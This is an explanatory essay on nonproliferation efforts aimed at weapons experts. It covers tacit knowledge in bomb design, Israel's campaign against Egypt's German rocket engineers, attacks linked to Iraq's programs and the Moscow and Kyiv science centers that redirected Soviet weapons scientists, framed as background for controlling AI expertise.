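# Nonproliferation aimed at people: employing, tracking and killing weapons scientists, and what it suggests for AI expertise

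## Why weapons programs depend on people

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states and groups that do not have them. Most of it deals with equipment and materials. Governments restrict the sale of sensitive equipment, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, keeps account of uranium and plutonium. Governments have also focused on the people who know how to build the weapons. They have paid such people to do other work, drawn up lists of them, questioned them, imprisoned them and killed them. Salem and Shalev (2026) reported in *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe* that Israel, alongside the United States, was still killing Iranian nuclear scientists in the spring of 2026. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar choice between controlling equipment (computing chips) and controlling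 people (researchers and engineers).

### What a program needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium. To get it, a state needs enrichment plants or reactors, along with furnaces, machine tools and measuring instruments. It also needs people who can turn the material into a usable weapon, a stage called weaponization. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, gives a longer list that includes chemists, electronics specialists, money, a test site and institutions able to run a very large construction project.

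Fissile material is easier for outsiders to control than equipment or skill. Producing it on any scale is hard to hide. The workforce that built the American wartime reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000. Inspectors can weigh and seal the material, and an enemy can seize it or bomb the plant. Equipment is harder to police because much of it has civilian uses, but customs officers can still intercept it. Nobody can weigh or intercept skill in the same way. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, argues that nobody can dismantle knowledge as they would a warhead or a centrifuge. Former intelligence and security officials made a similar point about Iran in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026), saying that after two rounds of war the country still had enriched uranium, centrifuges and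 the expertise to rebuild.

Whether governments have a reason to focus on individual weapons scientists depends on how hard their skills are to acquire. If a competent engineer could learn those skills in a library, removing one engineer from a program would achieve very little.

### The case for tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, makes the best-known argument that written records are not enough to build nuclear weapons. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and by working beside experts, and which documents do not fully convey. Riding a bicycle is the stock example, because most adults can do it but few could explain how. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons design rests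 partly on tacit knowledge, so if a generation of designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb to some degree, even with the old drawings.

Their evidence, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, begins with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. By early 1943 its physicists already had the basic idea of the weapon and most of the relevant nuclear physics. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining, since the design would be easy once the plutonium arrived. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the site allowed for about forty people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered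 around 3,000. Most of the added work was engineering that the physicists had not foreseen, such as casting explosives without flaws and learning to shape plutonium, a metal nobody had handled before.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer models of up to a million lines of code but did not trust them alone. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25 percent of it. One designer tried to set down the craft in a classified textbook and failed. Newcomers with a strong background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working under senior colleagues. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Machinists also held some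 of the skill, as did production workers who knew how to fill gaps in the written specifications.

Many of these interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that only practiced judgment keeps weapons reliable supports their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of judgment either. They also acknowledge that nearly all their interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined warheads, which leave far less room for error than a basic bomb.

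The spread of the bomb to other countries provides evidence, independent of anyone's testimony, that drawings were not enough to build one. The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show that states with drawings did not move much faster than the Americans did.

| Program | Start | First test | Years | Close contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
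| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet case is the strongest evidence that having a bomb design is not enough. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, handed over a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb, and Stalin gave the project the highest priority, but the Soviet team still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Britain's program employed Fuchs for a time, along with other Los Alamos veterans, yet its engineers were solving serious problems until the last weeks before the first test. According to American officials, Pakistan received a proven design from China and then needed several years to master part of it.

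The two sociologists point out a large flaw in their comparison. Each of these states was building its fissile material industry while designing its weapons, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain and the Soviet Union also had economies to repair after the war. The case of the American laboratory at Livermore, founded in California in 1952, avoids the problem because Livermore could draw on the national stock of material and on Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. But Livermore had deliberately chosen a new kind of design, so the failures are weaker evidence about how hard it is to copy a design than they seem.

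### The objection that states rebuild the skill

All five programs in the table succeeded, and as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first test worked. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to stop a program by removing its experts. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) finds that states that have built nuclear weapons or come close almost always relied on their own scientists and almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work.

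She gives an example from Iran. Its engineers had the materials for their centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet a significant number of the machines destroyed themselves. Technicians had been assembling parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor. An experienced colleague would have mentioned this on the first day. The Iranians worked it out themselves, but lost some centrifuges and probably a few weeks.

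In Carrigan's account, though, states also learned from abroad. Many sent their first generation of nuclear scientists to train in other countries, often under a civilian energy program, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them went on to lead South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Tacit knowledge therefore crossed borders more through returning students than through hired experts. The usual term for this movement is brain drain, which here means any transfer of weapons knowledge to another state by emigration, visits, consulting or the training of foreigners. Carrigan complains that Western governments watched for Russian scientists leaving and paid little attention to people coming to Russia to learn.

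MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a state starting a weapons program now has advantages that earlier programs lacked. It knows from the start that a bomb is possible, which the Americans did not. It can buy equipment that earlier programs had to invent, and it can draw on people trained in civilian nuclear power. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, adds that nothing they found rules out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

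Dennis seems to offer the fairest reading of the dispute, which is that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", not a show stopper. A program without it fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. On that view, a government can gain time by employing, tracking or killing scientists, but it needs another plan for using that time, such as diplomacy or sanctions.

### Three tools

Redirection means paying weapons scientists to do civilian work or placing them in civilian jobs so that they don't build weapons or sell their skills. The largest effort followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, when science centers in Moscow and Kyiv gave grants to former weapons scientists. The scientists keep their knowledge, and redirection tries to change what they want to do with it.

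Inspectors interview weapons experts, and governments track their travel and their students, to learn who the experts are, where they go and what they have done. Carrigan proposed that IAEA members tell the agency who is going where to work or train. A list of experts doesn't directly prevent anything, but it may give warning, and it can reveal a program that satellites miss. A government could also use the list to detain or kill the people on it.

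The third tool is targeted killing, which here means a state deliberately killing a chosen individual who is not in its custody. Unlike a grant or an interview, a killing cannot be reversed if the state has picked the wrong person.

Governments began targeting weapons scientists before any country had the bomb. Toward the end of the Second World War, Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists, both to weaken any German bomb effort and to put the captives to work on their own programs. The United States also had a plan to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, calls such plots "products of desperation", which states turn to when they see no diplomatic or military way to meet a threat to their existence. Germany posed a much smaller threat than the Americans believed as they raced to build a bomb first. Dennis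 notes that Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project around October 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt gave initial approval to the American one. The captures also spread German expertise to the Allied and Soviet weapons programs.

The widest count of such cases comes from two American political scientists, Jordan and Whitlark, in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, published in June 2025. They have gathered nearly 100 instances between 1944 and 2025 of what they call scientist targeting, in which scientists were "captured, threatened, injured or killed" as states tried to prevent an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel allegedly account for the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union for others. Since 1950 the most frequent targets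 have been people working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

This total counts a warning to a supplier and a fatal shooting as one instance each, so it is not a death toll. Notre Dame International Security Center's *Targeting the Talent* describes an earlier talk in which Whitlark put the number of scientists killed at 48 and observed that this is not many if the strategy works. Many of the cases are also covert, and responsibility for them is only alleged.

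Jordan and Whitlark doubt that targeting scientists stops weapons programs. They write that losing an expert may delay a bomb but is unlikely to end the effort, and that Iran may have thousands more scientists. An attack may also turn the dead into martyrs, rally the public behind the government and strengthen its wish for a weapon. Their count alone cannot settle the matter, because states presumably target the scientists of programs that already frighten them. A targeted program that later advances might have advanced faster without the attacks, and one that stalls might have stalled anyway.

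### Four questions for every case

Because of that difficulty, we ask the same four questions about each case, whether the tool was a grant, an interview or a bomb.

1. Were the right people identified?
2. Did anything change compared with what would have happened anyway?
3. Could the people be replaced?
4. Who consented, and who was harmed?

Identifying the people who matter is harder than it looks, because the essential skill may belong to a machinist or assembly technician who is not named on any paper. Answering the second question requires a comparison that nobody can observe, and the wartime race with Germany shows how badly a government can misjudge it. The tools also differ sharply in how much choice they leave the scientist. He can turn down a grant but may have little freedom to refuse an interview, and a targeted killing gives no choice to him or to anyone nearby.

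A hypothetical program has twenty specialists and 40 person-years of work left, so it needs two years to finish. An attack kills ten of the specialists, and their successors take two years to train. The ten survivors complete 20 person-years of work in that time. The successors then join, and the full team of twenty finishes the remaining 20 person-years in one more year. The work takes three years instead of two, so losing half the staff delays the program by one year.

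If any specialist can do any part of the work, and the successors arrive before the survivors have finished, the delay equals the share of people lost multiplied by the training time, which here is half of two years, or one year. Even if a successor needed the ten years of training that American designers spoke of, the ten survivors could finish alone in four years, so the delay could not exceed two years.

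The result changes if people are not interchangeable. Suppose one of the dead was the only person who could do a particular step, the step would have taken him the full two years, and he had no deputy. Nobody can begin it until a successor has trained for two years, so it ends in year four, two years late. If training took ten years, the delay would be ten. Tacit knowledge matters most in cases like this, and this is where the two sides in the argument over Iran differ. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, which makes a case for the killings, accepts that a deep scientific base rebuilds itself over time, but argues that knowledge particular to the weapons work is much harder to replace in the near term. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, likewise said in Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* that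 Iran would fill the posts but struggle to replace the experience, and that fear might put some successors off.

A government that expects attacks can prepare for them. Iran gave every key scientist at least one deputy and had them work in groups of two or three, according to Israeli experts cited in Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, a Bosnian report relaying The Telegraph. If the deputies are as good as the people they replace, the training time in the example falls to almost nothing, which removes most of the delay.

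The example also leaves out the fissile material. If the program needed three years to get enough uranium, its specialists would have finished in year two without the attack and then waited. After the attack, they would finish in year three, just as the uranium arrived, so the loss of ten people would not delay the bomb.

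## Threats, bombs and job offers: foreign experts in Egypt and Iraq, 1962–1990

Egypt's rocket program of the early 1960s employed at most twenty German engineers, about as many specialists as the imaginary program in the example above, and few Egyptians could do their work. Israeli agents threatened, bombed and abducted people connected with the program, while West Germany tried to bring the engineers home by offering them jobs. The same small group faced both violence and job offers within about three years. Egypt was building missiles, not nuclear weapons. Israeli officials feared that it also planned nuclear or radioactive warheads, but American analysts found no evidence of such plans.

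### Why Egypt hired German engineers

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, concluded from the Suez war of 1956 that an arms industry, and missiles above all, could bring Egypt level with Israel. Riegler's *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (2014), which draws on Austrian, German and Swiss archives, is the fullest account of how foreign experts were recruited. Advertisements appeared in German and Austrian newspapers in the summer of 1958, and two companies belonging to the arms dealer Hassan Sayed Kamil recruited up to 600 specialists. Senior staff earned more than 7,000 Swiss francs a month and had two months' leave a year. The work itself also attracted them, because West Germany had agreed not to build rockets with a range above 32 kilometers.

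Most of the recruits built jet aircraft at Helwan, south of Cairo. The much smaller rocket team worked at Factory 333 in Heliopolis. The team's core came from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart and included the institute's founder, Eugen Sänger, and Wolfgang Pilz, who had worked at Peenemünde, the center of Nazi Germany's rocket program. Heinz Krug, the institute's former manager, stayed in Munich, where his company Intra bought metal sheet, instruments and valves for the team.

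Few of these people were leading experts. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientist Admits He Built High Space Rocket for Egypt* reports that Sänger thought three really skilled West German space scientists were still in Egypt after he left, along with about a dozen of lower standing. Pilz later described the job as teaching, with Egyptian groups doing the practical work under an experienced Egyptian engineer while the Germans checked it and helped where necessary. If that is accurate, Egypt was trying to acquire tacit knowledge as well as rockets.

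In July 1962 Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic (UAR), fired four rockets and paraded twenty more through Cairo. American intelligence analysts judged in *The Advanced Weapons Programs of the UAR and Israel* (1963) that the larger type could probably carry 500 pounds about 200 nautical miles, far enough to reach Israel. By December they expected half the missiles to miss their targets by more than 5 to 10 miles. They called the missiles' military value "trifling" in an estimate that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Intelligence Estimate on the UAR Missile Program*.

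### Israel's campaign

Israeli leaders saw a much greater danger. In August 1962 Isser Harel, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, brought Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion a stolen order in which Pilz listed parts for 900 missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from the journalist Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, reports that Harel chose his targets after the Mossad learned that the guidance system barely worked. Harel reasoned that Egypt could not mass-produce the missile until the Germans fixed this, and that the project would collapse without them. He decided to kidnap or kill them.

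Krug disappeared from Munich that September. Bergman writes that the Mossad abducted him to Israel, where he told interrogators what he knew over several months and offered to return to Munich as an Israeli agent. In Bergman's account, Harel judged this too risky and ordered one of his men to shoot Krug. Other writers place the killing near Munich. Riegler warns that much of the literature on the campaign gives few sources and that some of its authors are close to Israel's security establishment, so the details of Krug's death are less certain than his abduction.

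The specialists received threatening letters, some signed "The Gideonites". On November 27, 1962, a letter bomb badly injured Hannelore Wende, Pilz's secretary. The next day, a parcel bomb at Factory 333 killed five Egyptian workers and injured ten. In February 1963, a gunman in the West German town of Lörrach fired at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist working for Egypt, who escaped unhurt. Kamil's wife had died in a plane crash in July 1962, but nobody has established the cause. Apart from her, the known dead were the five workers and Krug, a buyer, and the attacks killed no German rocket engineers.

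The campaign collapsed in Switzerland. Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked for Egypt for about four months, had offered to inform for the Israelis in October 1962. He told them of two secret projects, one to fill warheads with radioactive cobalt-60 and the other to build two atomic bombs. Experts who evaluated his statements seriously doubted that the projects were technically feasible, but Harel acted as though the danger was proven.

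On March 2, 1963, Joklik and an Israeli agent, Joseph Ben-Gal, met the adult children of Paul Goercke, a senior rocket engineer, in a Basel hotel. Ben-Gal told them that their father must give up his work in Egypt by the end of the month, or nobody could guarantee his safety. Swiss police arrested both men. In June a court convicted them of coercion but sentenced them to only two months in prison, partly because it accepted that Ben-Gal believed his country was in mortal danger.

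By then Harel had resigned. He left on March 25, 1963, after a second assessment that Shimon Peres, the deputy defense minister, had pressed for. In it, the defense ministry and the armed forces found no proof that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction and dismissed Joklik as a charlatan. Ben-Gurion also had diplomatic reasons to stop Harel, since West Germany was secretly supplying Israel with weapons and had promised it large loans.

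American analysts reached the same view of the warheads. They judged that Egypt could not produce a nuclear weapon in the foreseeable future or make radiological weapons at all. Jewish Virtual Library's *Summary of U.S.-Israel Talks on UAR Military Capability* records an American official complaining, in talks with the Israeli general Yitzhak Rabin, that Israeli intelligence was overselling the threat to its own political leaders. Harel was right that the missile depended on the Germans. The American analysts also called the program "totally dependent on outside assistance" and thought it could not continue if the Germans withdrew. But Harel was wrong about what the missile would carry and how soon it would matter, and people died because of that mistake.

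### West Germany's job offers

West Germany's constitution guaranteed citizens the freedom to move and to choose their work, so officials said they could not forbid an engineer to sign a private contract in Cairo. On March 26, 1963, the day after Harel resigned, Hans Globke, the senior official in the chancellor's office, suggested finding the scientists other work instead.

Proposals for a law failed, partly because the foreign ministry feared that Arab governments would respond by recognizing East Germany. Officials also expected Nasser to replace any departing Germans with experts from the Soviet bloc. Some officials may have wanted the engineers to stay. Dr. Gronau, an engineer on the jet program, recalled that the military attaché at the West German embassy urged him to remain when he wanted to go home in the summer of 1962, according to JTA's *German Scientist Says Bonn Knew Its Men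 Were Aiding Nasser Jet Program*.

Austria took the same legal position. Israel counted several hundred Austrian citizens at Helwan. Peres asked an Austrian interviewer what the difference was between smuggling weapons and smuggling technical knowledge. He proposed restricting the scientists' passports and threatening to take away their citizenship. Austria's foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, refused to compel anyone, though he considered asking state-owned industry to tempt some of the technicians back.

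Pressure from an employer had worked once before the violence began. In 1961 the West German transport minister, whose ministry subsidized the Stuttgart institute, demanded the dismissal of every member involved in Egypt. Sänger left Cairo and later received a professorship in Berlin. Most of his colleagues stayed in Egypt because they had lost their positions at home and nobody had yet offered them anything comparable.

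Over the next few years, West Germany expanded its rocket test site at Lampoldshausen and joined a European project to build a space launcher, which gave rocket engineers the kind of work at home that they had gone abroad to find. Riegler describes the pay and conditions as very attractive. Goercke, his colleague Walter Schuran and five other technicians left the Egyptian rocket program.

Newspaper reports from 1964 and 1965 are less consistent. JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay*, based on unconfirmed reports, described a quiet campaign by West Germany and other Western governments to draw scientists away. It reported that two of about ten rocket scientists had already left and that some 120 engineers and skilled workers had given notice at a factory making aircraft fuselages. But JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* then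 reported that more than 120 Germans had arrived since early December, more than had left. Germans still in Cairo denied that offers from home had lured anyone away and claimed that two people were applying for each vacant job, according to JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*.

These reports are consistent if Egypt could replace technicians but not the leaders of the rocket team. Pilz refused to renew his contract and left in 1965. His lawyer then confirmed that no German held a senior post in the missile program, and Nasser was still looking for replacements, according to JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them*.

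### Why the missile program failed

The dates do not fit the claim, made in some accounts, that the Mossad's threats, together with diplomatic pressure, drove the scientists out of Egypt by the end of 1963.

| When | What happened | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | West German transport minister demands dismissals at the Stuttgart institute | Sänger leaves; most colleagues stay |
| September 1962 to March 1963 | Krug disappears; bombs, a shooting and threats follow | Pilz and Goercke are still working for Egypt |
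| From spring 1964 | Some salaries go unpaid; Kamil loses his contract and tells staff to go home; jobs open in West Germany | About 100 specialists leave Cairo |
| 1965 | Egypt breaks off relations with West Germany | Pilz leaves |
| June 1967 | Egypt loses the Six-Day War | The last foreign rocket experts prepare to leave |

Fear still had some effect. Joklik testified that he quit partly because Krug's disappearance made him afraid for his own safety, although Joklik is a poor witness. Engineers who stayed may also have become readier to accept an offer later. But fear could also keep experts in Egypt. Krug had vanished from Munich, and one German rocket expert in Egypt said in a television interview that he would not go home because the West German authorities had not sufficiently guaranteed his safety there, according to JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*.

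Job offers match the timing better, but they coincided with Egypt running out of the hard currency it used to pay the engineers. When more Germans went home in 1965, reports from Cairo gave three reasons, which JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* lists without ranking: low morale after the quarrel with Bonn, the lack of hard currency for salaries, and financial inducements from the German government and industry. An engineer whose salary has stopped does not need a very generous offer to move, so Bonn cannot be credited with all of these departures.

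Egypt's rocket program had technical problems before the foreign experts left. In 1963, with the senior team still in place, American analysts noted that the guidance system was at an early stage, that good European firms were reluctant to sell components, and that Egypt lacked money, factories and competent staff. The rockets still lacked guidance equipment in 1965. In 1966 the State Department listed structural faults, guidance difficulties and soaring development costs in a message reproduced as Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel-UAR Missile Development*. At the time, Israel estimated that Egypt had 50 to 60 missiles that needed only gyroscopes, the spinning devices that keep a missile on course, but the Americans disagreed.

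Riegler blames the missile program's failure more on Egypt's weak industry, technical and staffing problems and overspending than on sabotage. The jet aircraft program that ran alongside it supports his view, because it also failed, though nearly all the known attacks hit people or premises connected with the rockets. Ferdinand Brandner, the Austrian head of the jet engine team, had to cut its staff by half in 1965 because Egypt had no foreign currency left, and in 1969 Egypt closed the project and bought Soviet fighters. The comparison is imperfect, since West German employers also recruited workers from the aircraft program, but it suggests that the missile program would probably have failed even without the attacks.

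Redirection probably brought the end forward by removing the few people who might have solved the guidance problem, but it is impossible to say how much time that saved. The two tools also affected each other. Globke made his suggestion less than four weeks after the Basel arrests, and the scandal may have pushed Bonn to act, though Israeli diplomats were already demanding action.

By 1965 some Israeli officials doubted that removing the experts was useful. Abba Eban, who became foreign minister the following year, reportedly thought it would be clumsy to stop Nasser from wasting money on bad aircraft when he could buy good ones abroad for less. He was partly right, since Egypt later obtained Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. The foreign engineers had taught the Egyptians too little for them to continue alone, and in June 1967 the West German foreign ministry received a report that the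 rocket program was effectively over for that reason.

### Foreign experts and suppliers in Iraq

Iraq's nuclear program also began with foreign purchases. In the 1970s France sold Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak, and the Italian engineering firm SNIA Techint supplied laboratories for handling radioactive material. Foreign suppliers, who could refuse to deliver, therefore mattered to the program, as did the foreign experts who worked directly for Baghdad.

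Yahya El-Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer employed by Iraq, belonged to the second group. He dealt with the French side of the reactor project. Unknown attackers killed him in a Paris hotel in June 1980. Suspicion has always fallen on the Mossad, which had an obvious motive, but no court has convicted anyone and Israel has not acknowledged the killing. The attribution is therefore weaker than in Krug's case, where Bergman drew on internal Mossad reports.

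The attacks on suppliers came in the same year. Jordan and Whitlark write that the Mossad "allegedly" bombed the home of the Italian engineer Mario Fiorelli and the premises of his firm, SNIA Techint, as a warning to Europeans involved in the Iraqi project. The letters sent to the Germans in Egypt had a similar purpose, but this warning was aimed at companies, which had other customers and a reputation to protect. A company may be easier to frighten than a committed weapons scientist, since it can give up one contract and stay in business.

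There is little sign that the attacks of 1980 were enough to scare off the suppliers. French personnel were still at the reactor site in June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed it. The Israeli government would have had less reason to risk the raid if it had believed the attacks had worked.

Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms ended because of the air raid and the war with Iran, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). The program continued in secret. The State Department's intelligence analysts had warned at the time of the raid that it might do more harm than good by leading Iraq to evade inspectors. A decade later, international inspectors were shocked by how far the program had advanced.

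Iraq's own scientists did most of that work, which fits Carrigan's finding that successful and near-successful programs relied on domestic staff. With the French reactor gone, they turned to enriching uranium themselves. One foreigner's death in Paris had left nearly all of them in place, and the raid gave their government a reason to employ more. The bombs of 1980 also did not deter a few German specialists from selling Iraq centrifuge designs and advice in the late 1980s.

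Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing an enormous gun for Iraq, intended to fire projectiles over very long distances. He had reportedly also advised on Iraq's missiles, but he had no part in its nuclear program. A gunman shot him dead outside his Brussels apartment in March 1990. The Mossad is again most often suspected, but Bull had worked for several governments and made other enemies, and the Belgian investigation produced no conviction.

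Iraq never finished the full-size gun. Bull comes closer than anyone else in these cases to being irreplaceable, because the design depended on decades of his own experiments. But his death is not the only explanation for the gun's failure. British customs officers seized sections of the barrel within weeks of his death, and the embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 would have stopped further deliveries anyway. The missile program had its own Iraqi staff and a stock of Soviet-made Scuds to modify, and Iraq fired modified Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia less than a year after Bull died.

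## The science centers in Moscow and Kyiv

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Western governments had to think about tens of thousands of people who had worked on Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, compared with the few hundred foreigners who had built aircraft and rockets for Egypt. Many of the Soviet specialists no longer earned a living wage. The governments chose redirection, as West Germany had in the 1960s, but this time they created permanent organizations to run it. The larger, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), opened in Moscow, and the smaller, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), opened in Kyiv.

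### The fear of 1991 and 1992

Nobody had a list of the Soviet experts. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people, from scientists to technicians, had done the central work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Russia, and another 40,000 to 50,000 had knowledge that might interest a hostile state. These are the Moscow center's own figures, reported in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). Officials of the two centers later estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, not counting junior staff, had worked across the Soviet Union, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The upper figure is more than twice the lower one, so any claim about the share of experts the centers reached is very uncertain.

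The fall in pay is better documented. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, and institutes often paid months late. The Ioffe Institute in St. Petersburg spent 25 percent of its budget on salaries in 1991 and 65 percent in 1995, which left almost nothing for equipment. Its director estimated that its total budget had fallen to about 5 percent of its 1991 value in real terms. At Arzamas-16, a closed city with a nuclear weapons design laboratory like Los Alamos, state funding fell to about a quarter of its earlier level.

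Western officials expected Iraq, Iran and North Korea to make offers to people in this position, and also worried about terrorist groups. The fear had some basis, since Iraq had recently found sellers even in West Germany, a much richer country. But most of the Soviet experts had never worked abroad, and the Russian state still controlled the movements of people with security clearances, especially in the closed cities.

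### The agreement and its opponents

Germany proposed an international fund for Soviet weapons scientists in 1991. On February 17, 1992, US Secretary of State James Baker and President Boris Yeltsin met in the Kremlin and announced the Moscow center (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The European Community then took Germany's place, and Japan joined. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia signed the founding agreement in Moscow on November 27, 1992.

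Its stated purpose was to give weapons scientists in Russia, and in other former Soviet states that wished to join, opportunities to do peaceful work. Three terms mattered most in practice. Each donor chose which projects to support rather than paying into a common pool. The center's staff had diplomatic immunity. The center was exempt from most taxes and customs duties, so Russia could not take a share of the grants. Russia provided the offices and local staff, and the scientists' institutes kept paying for buildings and benefits such as housing.

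The Supreme Soviet, then Russia's parliament, objected that diplomatic immunity would protect spies, that audits would let foreigners into secret facilities, and that the agreement gave too little protection to Russian inventions. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, blame some of the trouble on the European side, which spent part of 1992 translating the text into all its official languages while Yeltsin's quarrel with parliament grew worse. Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in the autumn of 1993. On December 27 the four parties signed a protocol that put the agreement into effect provisionally, and the center officially opened on March 2, 1994. The new parliament never ratified the agreement, so it remained provisional.

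Ukraine didn't want to depend on a center in Moscow, so in 1993 it signed a separate agreement for one in Kyiv with the United States, Canada and Sweden. The European Union took Sweden's place in 1998. Ukraine had done little nuclear weapons design but had played a large part in the Soviet missile and space industry. The Kyiv center's board first met in December 1995 and approved 12 projects worth $1.6 million. It approved another 37 in May 1996, by which time about 1,000 people had grants. Scientists in Kharkiv, whose physics institute had worked on Soviet weapons, complained that 29 of those 49 projects had gone to institutes in Kyiv. The National Research Council attributed this partly to the Kyiv institutes having heard about the center sooner, and noted that many of Kharkiv's proposals were still going through Ukraine's own security review.

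### How a scientist got a grant

A team of scientists wrote a proposal for civilian research, such as a method of finding leaks in gas pipelines, and listed each member's name, specialty and experience. Their institute passed the proposal to the national government, which had to approve it and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. The center then checked that the proposal had a proper work plan and sent it to the donors.

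Russia and Ukraine controlled who could apply. The US State Department could not independently verify a scientist's weapons experience and relied on his government's word. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defense ministry never submitted a proposal, so American officials had no way to reach the people there. By May 1996, the Kyiv center had received 346 proposals, of which 128 had passed Ukraine's state security review.

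American officials examined about 1,000 proposals a year. One group rejected those that conflicted with US policy, for example because the institute worked with Iranian scientists in sensitive fields. Scientists from the American national laboratories and elsewhere judged the quality of the research. A third group looked for military uses, and turned down a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. In 1996 the United States required 60 percent of a team to have weapons experience. By 2001 it wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half the team on a project it funded alone.

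Many good proposals still got no American money. Before the Moscow center's board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31. It sometimes chose a scientifically weak project because it wanted contact with a particular institute. After the board approved a project, the center's staff agreed on a work plan with the team, and work could begin when the center's director signed the contract.

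The center then paid each scientist directly. Team members filled in timesheets and the institute sent quarterly financial reports, which the center checked before transferring the money to each person's bank account. Institutes received no more than 10 percent of a project's cost for electricity, heat and other overhead.

Scientists received much more when they were paid directly. From 1994 to 1999 the US Energy Department ran a similar program that paid institutes, which then paid their staff. Three major Russian nuclear institutes reported that taxes and payroll deductions took 53 to 76 percent of the money meant for salaries, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2000). When the Energy Department tested direct, tax-free payment at a virology institute in Siberia, scientists' take-home pay rose by up to 40 percent.

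Center staff visited every project at least once, compared timesheets with the financial reports and interviewed scientists in private. The State Department also sent Pentagon auditors to a sample of projects each year. Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. The checks covered only the project, and the contracts did not let auditors ask what a scientist did with the rest of his time. The contracts also did not forbid scientists to keep working on Russia's own nuclear weapons. Center officials said they had never tried to stop such work, and that their aim was to keep the knowledge from spreading abroad.

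### What an average project paid

In mid-1998 the average project at the Moscow center cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. By 2001 senior scientists earned an average of $20 to $22 a day, tax free.

An institute could take at most $32,000 of the $320,000 for overhead. If the team spent another $80,000 on computers, laboratory supplies and travel to conferences, $208,000 would be left for pay. At $21 a day, that would cover about 9,900 days of work, or nearly 4,000 a year. The centers counted 220 days as a full year, so this was enough to employ 18 people full time, or 40 people for 100 days a year each. Junior staff presumably earned less, so the money would have covered somewhat more days.

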